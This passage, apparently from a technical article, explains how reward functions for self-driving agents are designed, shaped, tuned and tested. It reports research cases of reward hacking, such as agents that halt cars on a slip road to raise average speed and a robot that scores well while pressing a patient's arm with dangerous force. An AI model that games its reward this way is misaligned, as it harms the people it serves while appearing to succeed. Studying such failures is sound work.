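Failures are often less obvious. The racing agent that Jaritz and colleagues built in 2018 earned more reward the closer it stayed to the centre of the track. Fast drivers use the full width of the track through bends, but this agent kept to the middle, and its designers acknowledged that this stopped it from finding the best line. Without the centre term, the car might have learned more slowly but ended up faster. A designer who looks only at how quickly the score rises early in training would not notice the lost speed.

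In their survey, Knox and colleagues found clear reward shaping in 13 publications, including eight of the ten they examined closely. None of these eight separates the shaping from the reward for outcomes or guarantees that the shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. Only two mention that they use shaping. Most also evaluate their trained agents by measures other than the return, so if an agent collides often, a reader can't tell whether it learned badly or learned what the reward encouraged.

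### Shaping that cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one form of shaping can't change which policy is best. It is the family that Muslimani and colleagues studied, in which each state s has a score. The score, or potential, Φ(s) is higher in more promising states. When the car moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

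F = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over a drive of three steps, with each step discounted as usual, the extra rewards are:

- first step: γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁);
- second step: γ²Φ(s₃) − γΦ(s₂);
- third step: γ³Φ(s₄) − γ²Φ(s₃).

The γΦ(s₂) from the first step cancels the −γΦ(s₂) in the second, and γ²Φ(s₃) cancels in the same way, leaving γ³Φ(s₄) − Φ(s₁). If the potential is zero whenever a drive ends, the total is −Φ(s₁), which depends only on where the car started. Every policy's expected return changes by the same amount, so the policies' ranking stays the same. With a potential based on distance to the goal, the cyclist would gain nothing by riding in circles.

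The potential has to be zero at every ending, including a crash. Suppose the potential is 10 points times the share of the route completed, with no discount. A car that crashes halfway has collected 5 extra points. If it keeps them, the shaping rewards crashing halfway more than staying parked, the same flaw that seven of the published reward functions had. Setting the potential to zero subtracts those 5 points in the final step. A car that arrives also loses its 10 points, so the reward for outcomes has to include the value of arriving.

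Ng and colleagues also proved that if the designer knows nothing more about the task, any extra reward that is not a difference of potentials could make a worse policy look best. A designer who knows more about the task can choose from a wider range of extra rewards. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes all the changes to a reward function that leave the best policies in a given task unchanged.

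The guarantee covers only which policy is best, not whether the agent will find it. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several common algorithms, this kind of shaping has the same effect as using the potentials as the agent's initial estimates of how good each state is. Well-chosen potentials therefore give the agent a head start, but it has to unlearn the errors in badly chosen ones.

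The cancellation also limits how much shaping can help with rare accidents. Shaping adds the same constant to the return of every drive from a given starting point, so the variance of the returns doesn't change. A policy-gradient method that uses only the return of the whole drive still faces a variance of 100 billion. Shaping helps algorithms that update their estimates at every step, because a drop in potential can signal danger before the crash.

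Intensive-care researchers use shaping because survival is a delayed outcome. In 2017, Raghu and colleagues trained a program on hospital records to recommend fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program received 15 points if the patient survived and −15 if the patient died. During treatment, it earned 0.125 points for each point by which the patient improved on the SOFA score, which rates organ failure from 0 to 24, and lost as much for each point of decline. These rewards nearly cancel, much like differences in potential, so the program gains no extra points when a patient gets worse and then recovers. An improvement across the whole scale earns only 3 points, a tenth of the difference between survival and death. But the reward also had terms that don't cancel, such as a small deduction whenever the score was above zero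 and didn't change, so the guarantee did not apply.

### Near misses

Cars narrowly avoid collisions much more often than they crash, so a penalty for near misses gives the agent far more to learn from. The most common measure of a near miss is time to collision, the gap to another vehicle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car that is 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of 2 seconds.

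This measure misses some dangers. Two cars that drive side by side at the same speed, 30 centimetres apart, are not getting any closer, so their time to collision is infinite. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, therefore combine several measures. When the paths of two vehicles cross, the penalty depends on the time to collision, calculated as if both were accelerating towards each other:

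penalty = −log₁₀(time to collision ÷ 7 seconds)

The penalty is zero at 7 seconds or more, 0.30 at 3.5 seconds, 0.85 at 1 second, and never more than 1. For a car driving behind another, it depends on the safe gap, which is the distance needed to stop if the car in front brakes as hard as it can. The follower is assumed to accelerate for 0.3 seconds and then brake gently. At 6 metres per second, the agent's top speed, the safe gap is 7.4 metres behind a car going equally fast and 9.7 metres from a stationary obstacle. A further penalty applies whenever the agent comes too close to anything, at any speed.

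The team trained three agents to cross junctions without traffic lights in CARLA. The first was rewarded for making progress and obeying traffic rules, the second also had terms for driving style and comfort, and the third had the risk penalty as well. All three lost points for colliding or leaving the road. The team tested the agents at junctions they had not seen before, with three levels of traffic.

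| Traffic | Agent's reward | Reached the goal | Collided | Left the road |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light | Progress and rules | 34.2% | 42.5% | 23.2% |
| Light | With style and comfort | 64.0% | 35.5% | 0.2% |
| Light | With risk penalty | 73.1% | 19.6% | 7.3% |
| Medium | Progress and rules | 26.6% | 55.6% | 17.7% |
| Medium | With style and comfort | 45.5% | 53.9% | 0.1% |
| Medium | With risk penalty | 60.6% | 30.5% | 8.9% |
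| Heavy | Progress and rules | 21.2% | 61.9% | 16.7% |
| Heavy | With style and comfort | 36.3% | 62.7% | 0.0% |
| Heavy | With risk penalty | 48.4% | 38.8% | 12.8% |

Abouelazm and colleagues report that the approach lowers collision rates by 21 percent on average. That figure matches the drop in percentage points from the second agent's average collision rate of 50.7 percent to the third agent's 29.6 percent. The relative reduction is about 42 percent.

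Some of the improvement came from replacing one kind of failure with another. In heavy traffic, collisions fell by 23.9 percentage points, but the share of drives that ended off the road rose by 12.8 percentage points. The car may have been leaving the road to keep its distance from others. The risk penalty makes this possible because the car loses points for every step near another vehicle and never gets them back, so the penalty can change which policy is best.

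Even the third agent crashed in 20 to 39 percent of drives, and the reward values may partly explain this. The agent loses 50 points for a collision at full speed and earns 50 for reaching the goal near the centre of the lane, plus some for progress. By the indifference test, an agent that crashed on half its drives would still score at least as well as one that stayed parked. The near-miss penalty helped the agent learn to avoid collisions, but the penalty for a collision itself was still very small.

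### Driving lessons without a collision penalty

Huang and colleagues asked whether warnings about danger could replace the collision penalty. The warnings come from vision-language models, which are trained on images and text. One model compares an overhead view of the traffic with the sentence "the road is clear with no car accidents" and with a second sentence about two cars that have collided. The closer the image is to the first sentence and the further from the second, the higher the speed that earns the car the most reward.

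A larger model runs when a detector finds a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcycle or animal in the front camera's view. It describes the risk in the last few images in words, for example that a pedestrian is crossing ahead, and the resulting score lowers the target speed. The car's reward also depends on how well it keeps to its lane and how steadily it drives. None of these models runs in the finished car, so they can be slow without delaying its reactions.

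In the experiment, the team removed the direct penalty for all collisions. Hitting a car still ended the drive, but hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist did not. The team compared their reward with an earlier version that uses only fixed sentences (VLM-RL) and with a hand-written reward for smooth driving (ChatScene).

| Reward, without a collision penalty | Late training drives that hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Test routes completed | Average collision speed in tests |
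| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatScene | 33% | 47% | 3.9 km/h |
| VLM-RL | 34% | 40% | 4.6 km/h |
| DriveVLM-RL | 27% | 50% | 0.7 km/h |

The DriveVLM-RL agent hit things at much lower speeds, which suggests that it had learned to brake near people. It still hit a vulnerable road user in more than a quarter of its late training drives, and the results come from only three training runs per reward, with wide variation between runs. With the usual penalty, the same three methods had completed 40, 40 and 57 percent of the test routes. Removing it changed these shares by at most 7 percentage points, which is within the variation between runs, so the penalty had little effect on route completion.

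Crashing into a car also lost the agent future reward, because it earned between 0 and 1 point at every step and the crash ended the drive. The result for pedestrians and cyclists is therefore better evidence that the warnings alone can teach some caution.

The method also depends heavily on the town it was trained in. In four other simulated towns, the agent trained with the usual penalty completed about 6 percent of its routes on average, less than half as many as the agent trained with the ChatScene reward. The agent with the usual penalty still had the lowest average collision speed in all four towns.

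### Raising the penalty as the agent improves

Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small collision penalty and increasing it during training until it reaches its true value. The agent can practise under the smaller penalties first, and the final reward function still penalises collisions by the right amount.

The junction agent shows how small the first penalty has to be. Suppose it crashes on a share c of its crossings. A completed crossing scores 1.8 points more than staying parked, so driving scores better only if the penalty is below about 1.8 ÷ c:

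| Crossings that end in a crash | Highest penalty at which driving beats parking |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 17 points |
| 1 in 100 | 180 points |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,800 points |
| 1 in 1 million | 1.8 million points |
| 1 in 25 million | 45 million points |

If the penalty rises faster than the agent improves, the agent goes back to staying parked. If it rises too slowly, the agent spends much of its training on habits it will have to give up. The designer also has to distinguish the temporary penalty from the final one, because an engineer who sees good driving with the penalty at 1,800 points may be tempted to stop raising it. The last stage of training is as noisy as before, since by then the agent hardly ever crashes and loses a huge number of points when it does.

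### Practising dangerous situations

A simulator can make dangerous situations more common than they are on the road. Suppose that a child runs out from behind a van once in a million drives, that the car fails to stop in one out of a thousand such cases, and that all accidents happen this way. The accident rate is then one in a billion drives, as in the overtaking example.

If the designer stages the situation in half of all practice drives, the car has an accident about once in 2,000 drives. To keep the average correct, the designer weights each staged drive by the situation's true probability divided by its probability in the simulator, which is one millionth divided by a half, or 0.000002. An accident with a penalty of 10 billion then enters the average as a loss of 20,000 points. Accidents still lower the expected return by 10 points (20,000 ÷ 2,000), but they now add 200,000 (20,000²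 ÷ 2,000) to the variance instead of 100 billion. The designer can estimate the 10-point loss to within a point from about 200,000 drives.

None of the other remedies reduces the noise this much without changing the payoffs. But the designer has to know which situations are dangerous and how often they occur. If children run out ten times as often as the designer thinks, the agent learns to accept ten times too much risk from them. A danger nobody thought of stays as rare in the simulator as before, or is missing altogether. Leaving out the weights avoids the need for exact frequencies, but the agent then learns to drive as if children ran out on every second drive, and it may crawl past every parked van.

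A designer can train a second agent to create dangers instead of listing them. *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Seita and colleagues, 2019) tested this in a racing simulator. After every ten actions by the driver, the second agent took control for one action and tried to make the car crash. The driver also learned to avoid actions whose value was uncertain, meaning that its ten separate value estimates disagreed.

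When the team tested the drivers against a trained adversary, a standard agent lost 4 points per drive to crashes and getting stuck. Of two equally cautious drivers, the one trained with random disturbances lost 2 points and the one trained with the adversary lost 0.1. A driver that faced the adversary from the start never earned any reward, so the team first let the driver practise alone for 550,000 steps. An adversary that takes control of the car is also an odd model of traffic, where the danger usually comes from other people's actions.

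### Learning from the worst drives

A risk-averse objective gives bad drives more weight than they get in the expected return, which weights every drive equally. The most common choice is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, the average return of the worst drives, such as the worst 5 percent. In a batch of 400 drives, the algorithm would improve the average of the worst 20 and ignore the other 380.

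Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, point out two problems with algorithms of this kind. The algorithms waste data, typically throwing away 95 to 99 percent of their drives. They also suffer from "blindness to success", which means that when the agent tries something clever and it works, the algorithm ignores the drive because it scored well.

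They illustrate this with a maze. The agent earns 16 points for reaching the exit and loses 1 point per step. In 20 percent of attempts, a guard on the short path takes an average of 32 points. The short path has the higher average return, because the expected loss to the guard is only 6.4 points, but the long path has the higher return in the worst 5 percent of attempts. The standard method learns neither path, because early in training as many as 90 percent of attempts reach neither the exit nor the guard and have the same low return. The worst 5 percent then all have the same return, so comparing them doesn't show which actions were better, and the policy stops changing.

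An agent that is just learning to drive can get stuck in the same way if more than 5 percent of its drives end in a crash and every crash has the same return. A penalty that rises with impact speed would help, because some crashes would then have higher returns than others.

Greenberg and colleagues avoid the problem by averaging over all drives at first and slowly narrowing the average to the worst ones, while the simulator produces more of the conditions in which the agent does badly. In one example where a car follows another, the agent trained on the ordinary average has an accident, the one trained with the standard CVaR method stays too far back, and theirs keeps a safe distance.

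For accidents as rare as one in a billion, CVaR on its own allows a smaller penalty but doesn't reduce the standard error. Among the worst 1 percent of drives, such an accident occurs once in 10 million. A penalty of 100 million lowers the average of those drives by 10 points, the same amount by which a penalty of 10 billion lowers the average of all drives. The variance is a hundred times smaller, at about 1 billion, but the algorithm uses only one drive in a hundred, so the standard error stays the same.

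CVaR also changes how much accidents count. If a designer derives the collision penalty from the official value of a life and then trains on the worst 1 percent of drives, each accident counts up to a hundred times as much as that value implies, and the car will be more cautious than the value justifies. A designer may want the extra caution, but should then describe it as a choice about risk and not as a way to make learning easier.

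## Training, observing and revising the numbers

After training an agent, the designer can watch it drive and change the rewards if the driving looks wrong. Most designers do this many times. It helps only if the rewards are at fault and the designer can tell how changing them will affect the driving.

### Wrong weights, wrong measures and wrong scope

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on rewards that were wrong on purpose. For each task they wrote down a true reward, which describes what the designer wants, and at least one proxy reward, which stands in for it and differs from it in a known way. The agent learned only from the proxy, and the team then scored its behaviour with the true reward. The tasks were traffic control, an epidemic, insulin dosing for diabetes and an Atari game, all simulated. The nine proxies contained three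 kinds of error:

- Wrong weight: the proxy covers the right outcomes in the wrong proportion. For example, the designer wants short commutes and little acceleration, but penalises acceleration too lightly.
- Wrong measure: the proxy measures the right idea in a different way, such as average speed in place of average commute time.
- Wrong scope: the proxy covers only some of the roads or some of the time. A city that monitors speed only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

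In one experiment, cars join a highway from a slip road. The agent controls the acceleration of some of the cars, and the others follow a standard model of human driving. The true reward favours short commutes and gentle acceleration, but the proxy replaces commute time with average speed. Agents with small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road. The highway traffic no longer had to slow down, so the average speed rose even though the passengers in the stopped cars made no progress.

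Average speed and average commute time can rise together, as an invented example shows. Suppose ten cars each have a kilometre to drive. If they all merge and drive at 20 metres per second, the average speed is 20 and each car takes 50 seconds. If one car stays stopped on the slip road, the other nine can drive at 25. The average speed, which is the proxy, then rises by an eighth to 22.5, even counting the stopped car as zero. The nine cars take 40 seconds each. If the tenth waits ten minutes before it follows them, the average commute doubles to (9 × 40 + 640) ÷ 10 = 100 seconds.

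Pan and colleagues varied the size of the networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. With five of the nine proxies, larger networks earned less true reward. In four of those five cases, the drop was sudden, and behaviour changed qualitatively at a certain network size, as it did on the slip road. A designer who had tested only smaller networks would have had little warning of the drop.

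| Error in the proxy | Proxies tested | True reward fell with larger networks | The fall was sudden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong weight | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong measure | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Nine proxies are too few to support a general rule, especially since the team chose how wrong to make each one. The "wrong measure" row also includes a proxy for the epidemic task that omits political cost.

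Training an agent for longer or giving it finer control can also expose a bad proxy. In the Atari game, a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement looked harmless when the team compared network sizes. But when they trained one agent for longer, its true reward rose at first and then fell. In the traffic task, letting the agent control acceleration more finely lowered the true reward, while the proxy reward stayed about the same.

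The team compared proxy and true reward over 30 runs of each agent. The two were positively correlated in most cases, even where the agent had learned to exploit the difference between them. A designer can therefore confirm that high-scoring drives are usually good and still miss the problem, because the check covers only the drives that current agents produce. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient has the same limitation.

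One of the five failures, in the diabetes task, is open to dispute. The proxy there measures the health risk from dangerous blood-sugar levels, and the true reward is the patient's expected treatment cost. Larger networks reduced the risk but used so much more insulin that treatment became more expensive, with an emergency visit priced at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. Pan and colleagues have in mind a patient who struggles to pay. A patient with good insurance might prefer the larger network's treatment and so consider the proxy the better reward.

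The team also tried to detect bad agents automatically by comparing each agent's choices with those of a smaller agent that a person had approved. A detector's score was how often it rated a randomly chosen bad agent as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would score 50 percent. Each detector scored below 60 percent on at least one task. For the highway merge, when average speed was the proxy, the three detectors with reported results scored between 53 and 71 percent.

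### Adding and removing terms in driving rewards

Later driving studies changed the terms in reward functions that already worked. In *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a planner that uses camera images to pick one of 16,384 ready-made trajectories, each four seconds long. The planner learns from scores that fixed rules assign to every trajectory, rather than by copying what a human driver did in each scene. The team trained one version with safety terms only, a second with progress added, and a third with comfort as well, then scored each out of 100 on recorded driving scenes.

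| Terms in the training reward | Avoiding at-fault collisions | Progress | Smoothness from one plan to the next | Overall score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | 98.6 | 63.3 | 24.5 | 72.0 |
| Safety and progress | 98.4 | 83.8 | 49.8 | 82.4 |
| Safety, progress and comfort | 97.8 | 84.1 | 77.2 | 85.3 |

Some of the increase in the overall score is expected, because the score combines the same terms as the full reward and each version was trained on more of them. The collision score fell slightly, from 98.6 to 97.8 out of 100, which means its gap from a perfect score grew by more than half. A designer who looked only at the overall score in the last column would see steady improvement and miss the decline in safety.

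Adding progress to the reward also made the ride smoother, although the reward still had no comfort term. Perhaps many trajectories in a scene are equally safe, and the reward did not favor the steady ones until it included progress.

The rules multiply the safety results by a weighted average of the other terms, so a collision can reduce a plan's whole score to zero. When the planner is unsure what will happen, this scoring still trades crash risk against the other terms. Suppose a safe plan scores 0.8, and a faster one scores 0.9 if it works and 0 if it crashes. If the probability of a crash is p, the faster plan has the higher expected score when 0.9 × (1 − p) is more than 0.8, which is true for any p below 1 in 9.

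The size of a single penalty can also shift the balance. Li and colleagues subtract 0.2 from a plan's score if it differs too abruptly from the previous plan. With this penalty, the planner's progress score fell from 89.3 to 84.1, while its score for smoothness between plans rose from 53.8 to 77.2. The overall score rose only from 84.2 to 85.3, so it barely reflected how much the driving had changed.

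In *Driving is a Game*, Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied both the weights and the terms of another planner. The planner generates up to 128 possible trajectories, predicts how other road users will respond, and picks the trajectory with the best total. Progress has a weight of 0.9, comfort 0.15, and a collision counts −1.5. Changing these weights made little difference on a set of difficult scenes. Removing a whole term clearly lowered the planner's score on those scenes, and removing progress lowered it most. Removing the collision terms hurt performance more on a set of lane changes in traffic than on the difficult scenes.

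The team kept the weights within reasonable ratios, for example by never giving comfort more weight than progress. The planner also chooses from a list of trajectories that already keep to the road and the speed limit, rather than learning its behaviour from the reward, so a bad weight can do only limited harm. An agent that learns its own steering and acceleration has many more ways to exploit a mistake, as the cars on the slip road did.

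In self-play experiments in 2026, Distelzweig and colleagues compared an agent trained on their simple reward with one trained on the complex reward, which adds terms such as comfort and lane position. Both trained for 100 billion steps. The agent with the simple reward caused almost no collisions among cars driven by the self-play policy. Its collision rate was about ten times as high among rule-based cars, and did not fall steadily with more training. The complex reward produced the same pattern with a wider gap. The extra terms could not fix this problem because it came from the traffic the agents had trained in.

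Leaving comfort out seems to have made the ride less comfortable. On the nuPlan benchmark, the self-play agent scored 39 out of 100 for comfort, while a rule-based planner that takes comfort into account scored 95. However, the two planners also differ in many other ways.

The same team also tested their aggressive, normal and cautious drivers. The aggressive driver, with a collision weight of 0.2 instead of 3, collided most often, as expected. The cautious driver collided slightly more often than the normal one, even though it had the same collision weight, a lower target speed and stronger penalties for discomfort and poor lane position. The researchers think its hesitation in dense traffic provoked some of the collisions.

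### When the exact weight matters

When a planner picks from a list of trajectories, changing a weight affects its choice only if a different trajectory then scores highest. Suppose one trajectory scores 0.8 for progress and 1 for comfort, and another scores 0.9 for progress and 0 for comfort. With weights of 0.9 on progress and 0.15 on comfort, the totals are 0.87 and 0.81, so the planner takes the comfortable one. If only the progress weight changes, it must rise above 1.5 before the faster trajectory wins. Deleting the comfort term also makes the faster trajectory win, because it sets the comfort weight to zero, a much larger change than most designers would try when adjusting a weight.

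Similarly, in the left-turn example, an 8-second wait at 1 point a second loses 8 points, so the car goes when the crash probability is below 8 divided by the collision penalty. Suppose every gap in a test has a crash probability either below 1 in 10 million or above 1 in 100. Then any penalty between 800 and 80 million points leads to exactly the same turns. At a junction where many gaps have a risk of 1 in 10,000, the car would take all of those gaps with a penalty of 800 and none of them with a penalty of 80 million. A designer who tested the car only at the first junction might wrongly conclude that the penalty hardly matters.

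A choice on a continuous scale, such as speed, changes whenever a weight changes, though the change can be small. In the earlier speed model, doubling the value of an accident lowered the best speed by 13 percent.

Benchmark scores are a poor guide to weights that govern rare accidents. If a new weight raises the crash rate from 1 in a million scenes to 1 in 100,000, a benchmark with 300 scenes has only a 0.3 percent chance of containing a crash. If weights have "little effect" on such a benchmark, that supports leaving the balance between comfort and progress unchanged, but it doesn't show that every large collision penalty is adequate.

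### Tuning by trial and error

Most designers adjust the weights or terms of a reward until they like how the trained agent drives, rather than deriving the weights from values as the earlier sections described. Knox and colleagues examined a set of driving rewards and asked the researchers who designed them how they had chosen the numbers. All eight teams that described their process had used some version of this trial-and-error method.

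Trial and error can catch obvious faults in a reward. Knox and colleagues found no driving agents that had learned something blatantly absurd, such as circling forever to collect points. They suggest that designers using trial and error would have noticed such behaviour and changed the reward before publishing. Less obvious faults can survive, however, and the method can introduce new ones.

Their main objection is that the reward function defines the task, and a designer should not redefine the task to suit the program trying to solve it. The junction agent, for example, learns to stay parked if it faces the full crash penalty of 45 million points from the start. If the designer lowers the penalty to 15 points and the agent starts to drive, the lower penalty has also changed what counts as good driving. The agent loses 0.05 points a second, so waiting 8 seconds for a safe gap loses it 0.4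 points. A crash scores 15.9 points less than a completed crossing, so the agent would accept a crash risk of up to 0.4 ÷ 15.9, or about 1 in 40, to avoid the wait. More training or a better algorithm can't correct this, because taking those risks maximizes the agent's expected reward. The designer can avoid the problem by lowering the penalty only for the early stages of training and then raising it to its full value.

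Trial and error can also overfit, leaving the designer with numbers that work in the tests but fail elsewhere. Some of this is luck. Suppose a designer tries 20 sets of weights and tests each agent on 100 drives. If all 20 agents really crash on 10 percent of drives, there is about a 70 percent chance that at least one of them crashes five times or fewer. The designer picks that one and believes the new weights have halved the crash rate. A second test on fresh drives would probably show about 10 crashes.

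A reward can also overfit to the learning algorithm. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) found that a reward function that works well with one algorithm and its settings can work badly with others, and reported signs of the same overfitting when experts were observed designing rewards. The experts also tended to judge each action in each situation by itself, although an agent maximises the sum of rewards over the whole run. Someone who thinks this way might give a car 1 point for every second in its lane and deduct 50 for a collision, because a collision is much worse than a second of good driving. But a car that crashes after 51 seconds in its lane would then score 1 point, which is more than the 0 points for a car that never set off.

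This kind of overfitting makes comparisons between algorithms unfair, because the reward fits the one used for tuning. It also makes short tests risky, and Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually tune with short training runs and then train the final agent for longer. A reward can look fine during tuning because the agent is not yet good enough to exploit it, then fail with more training, as it did for the Atari agent whose true reward first rose and then fell. The slip road example shows the same danger for designers who tune with a small network and then switch to a larger one.

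### Telling a bad reward from a bad learner

When a trained car does something wrong, the designer needs to know whether the reward encouraged it. Knox and colleagues suggest a version of the preference-order test that compares a recorded drive containing the bad behaviour with the same drive changed only enough to remove it. If the bad drive has the higher return, the reward probably encouraged the behaviour.

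Suppose a car has learned to follow others too closely, which gets it to its destination 2 seconds sooner. The reward deducts 1 point for each second of delay and 1,000 for a crash, so in a recorded drive without a crash, following closely earns 2 extra points. Most drives with this habit end well, so the designer also has to account for a crash risk that the recording doesn't show. If following closely adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a crash, it lowers the expected return by 1 point, for a net gain of 1 point. In that case the agent has learned correctly, and the designer should change the reward.

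If the penalty for a crash is 10 million points, the added risk lowers the expected return by 10,000. The reward already strongly discourages the habit, but the agent has not learned to avoid it. The designer should then try to fix the training, for example by giving the car more practice with vehicles that brake suddenly. Raising the penalty again would make the returns noisier and might make learning harder.

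Knox and colleagues consider trial and error sound in two cases. Designers may freely tune shaping rewards if they keep them separate from the reward for outcomes, because shaping is part of the method for solving the task. They may also change the reward for outcomes if watching the agent has taught them something about what they want. For instance, a designer might notice that the car often stops across a pedestrian crossing and realise that the reward leaves out the delay to people on foot. Adding that delay corrects the description of the task. Designers can check a change by asking whether they would also make it with a different learning algorithm. They would still add the pedestrian delay, but they would not cut the penalty to 15 points, a change made to get the agent to start driving.

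### Aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS X is a strong counterexample to the view that designers should not tune the numbers that define a task. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed this family of systems to succeed TCAS, the equipment that tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its designers assign a large penalty to a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and much smaller penalties to alerting the pilots and to changing an instruction already given.

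The system's designers use dynamic programming instead of having it learn by trial and error. This method works backwards from the possible ends of an encounter to find the action with the lowest expected cost in each situation. They store the results in a table that the equipment uses in flight. Engineers then test the table in many simulated encounters and measure how often aircraft nearly collide and how often pilots receive an alert. If either happens too often, they change the costs and compute a new table.

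Suppose that a near collision carries a penalty of 1,000 points and an alert carries a penalty of 1. The system then issues an alert whenever doing so lowers the probability of a near collision by more than 1 in 1,000. If pilots receive so many alerts that they might stop trusting them, the engineers can raise the penalty for an alert to 2, which raises the threshold to 1 in 500. The engineers choose the penalties for the results they produce, so they don't need to believe that a near collision is 500 times as bad as an alert.

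This approach has a formal version. As *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) explains, Singh and colleagues in 2009 distinguished the reward that an agent learns from and the measure by which its designer judges the result, which they called fitness. The best reward function R* is then the one that leads to the fittest agent:

R* = the R that maximises E[ F( A(R) ) ]

A(R) is the policy that the learning procedure A produces from the reward R, F is its fitness, and E is the average over chance events in training and testing. On this view, tuning is just a search for R*, and the reward doesn't have to express anyone's values.

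The objection by Knox and colleagues also follows from the formula. R* depends on A, so a designer who changes the algorithm may need a different reward. This matters less for ACAS X because dynamic programming finds the best actions for its model of an encounter, so engineers aren't adjusting the costs to make up for a weak learning algorithm. They may still be compensating for errors in the model, such as assuming that pilots react faster than they do. A driving agent's training is far less predictable, and a designer often can't tell whether a change in its behaviour came from the new reward weights or from chance.

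Fitness also has to include the values that the reward no longer expresses. The engineers can measure near collisions and alerts separately, but if one table causes fewer near collisions and another causes fewer alerts, someone has to decide how many extra alerts to accept to prevent one near collision. For a self-driving car, someone has to decide how many minutes of delay to accept to prevent an injury. ACAS X shows that designers can tune a reward responsibly if they measure the results separately and decide beforehand which ones they will accept. The eight driving teams must also have judged their agents by something other than the reward, but some designers rely only on an impression of whether the car drives well.

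### Language models that write reward functions

Language models can now do much of this tuning. A designer describes the task in words, and the model writes several reward functions as short programs. A computer trains an agent with each one and sends the results back to the model, which revises the functions. In one run, a method called Eureka wrote eight reward functions for a simulated robot arm that has to press a button. After equal training, the agent with the best function succeeded in 89 percent of attempts, and the agent with the worst succeeded in none.

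*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, from the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, introduces BIRD, a benchmark for comparing such methods under equal conditions. The paper tests six published methods on four sets of simulated robot tasks, which range from opening drawers to walking and helping a patient. REvolve did best on three of the four sets. Otherwise, no method was consistently better than another.

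They also tested 30 choices in how to run the loop, and only four clearly helped:

- saving the version of each agent that earned the most reward during training, rather than the last one;
- giving the model a summary of the training results;
- judging reward functions by how well the agents did the task;
- showing the model its last four rounds of work.

Further rounds of revision brought less and less improvement. The team thinks this is because most of the reward functions are weighted sums, and in later rounds the model mainly adjusts the weights instead of changing the terms. This fits the driving results, in which missing terms usually did more harm than imprecise weights.

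The team combined simple choices into two methods that ranked first and second over all 21 tasks. They had tried 24 combinations on four of the tasks, which is itself trial and error and could have led to overfitting. But the ranking stayed the same when they left out those four tasks, and when they left out every task used during development.

High scores did not always mean good behaviour. On a set of tasks for a humanoid robot, 9 of 67 trained agents earned more than three quarters of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The team then wrote simple programs that earned similar rewards by hopping backwards or rocking on the spot. The flaw was therefore in the benchmark's reward, and any method that searched for a high score could find it.

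A more worrying case comes from a task in which a robot scratches a patient's itch. One agent scored well on the benchmark's reward even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, about the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. A separate reward, designed to reflect patients' preferences, gave the agent a low score. The designer would have noticed the problem by checking this second reward, but might have missed it on video because force is hard to see.

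Instead of using the benchmark's score, some of these methods have a model that can interpret images watch clips of each agent and judge how well it did. People may not be able to do this reliably either. Two members of the team rated clips for whether the agent had completed the task. Their ratings agreed fairly well with the benchmark scores on simple tasks with a robot arm, with a correlation of 0.78, but the correlation was only 0.36 on tasks that involve helping a patient and 0.26 for the humanoid robot. The model had also rated clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome. The team noticed this only because people looked at the clips, and then made new ones.

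Only two people rated the agent's behaviour, and both were authors of the study, so the ratings can't show how common unnatural behaviour is or what most people would think of it. The raters agreed well on whether the agent had completed a task (0.83) but less well on whether it had done so naturally (0.54). The example of the patient's arm doesn't depend on their opinion because the force was measured, but it is only one example, and the experiments did not include driving on roads.

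A designer of a self-driving car could use such a method to search for shaping rewards or to try many weights quickly. The search would still need a measure of good driving that includes rare crashes and harm to people outside the car. If a language model tests thousands of reward functions against a score that omits either of these, each test is another chance to find an agent that scores well by ignoring what was omitted.

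## Using limits or priorities instead of a price

A designer who would rather not choose a numerical penalty for a crash can limit crash risk, rank safety above every other goal, or put fixed safety rules around the learning agent. The designer can also train one agent for many penalties and choose among them later. Most of these methods still contain a penalty, but it can be harder to find.

### A limit and the price it implies

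In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent maximises its return subject to a limit, also called a constraint. If only travel time and crashes matter, the problem is

minimise T(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

where T is the average trip time under policy π, C is the probability of a crash per trip, and d is the limit. Suppose the agent could learn three policies:

| Policy | Trip time | Crashes per 10 million trips |
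| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 30 minutes | 1 |
| Middle | 25 minutes | 3 |
| Fast | 22 minutes | 10 |

A limit of 3 in 10 million rules out the fast policy, so the agent should learn the middle policy, which is quicker than the slow one.

A price can lead to the same choice as this limit. Let λ be the price of a crash in minutes, so that the best policy has the lowest T + λC. The middle policy is 5 minutes faster than the slow one but adds a crash risk of 2 in 10 million, so it is better if λ is below 5 ÷ 0.0000002, or 25 million. It is 3 minutes slower than the fast one but lowers the risk by 7 in 10 million, so it is better if λ is above 3 ÷ 0.0000007, or about 4.3 million. Any price between about 4.3 million and 25 million minutes therefore selects the middle policy, as the limit does.

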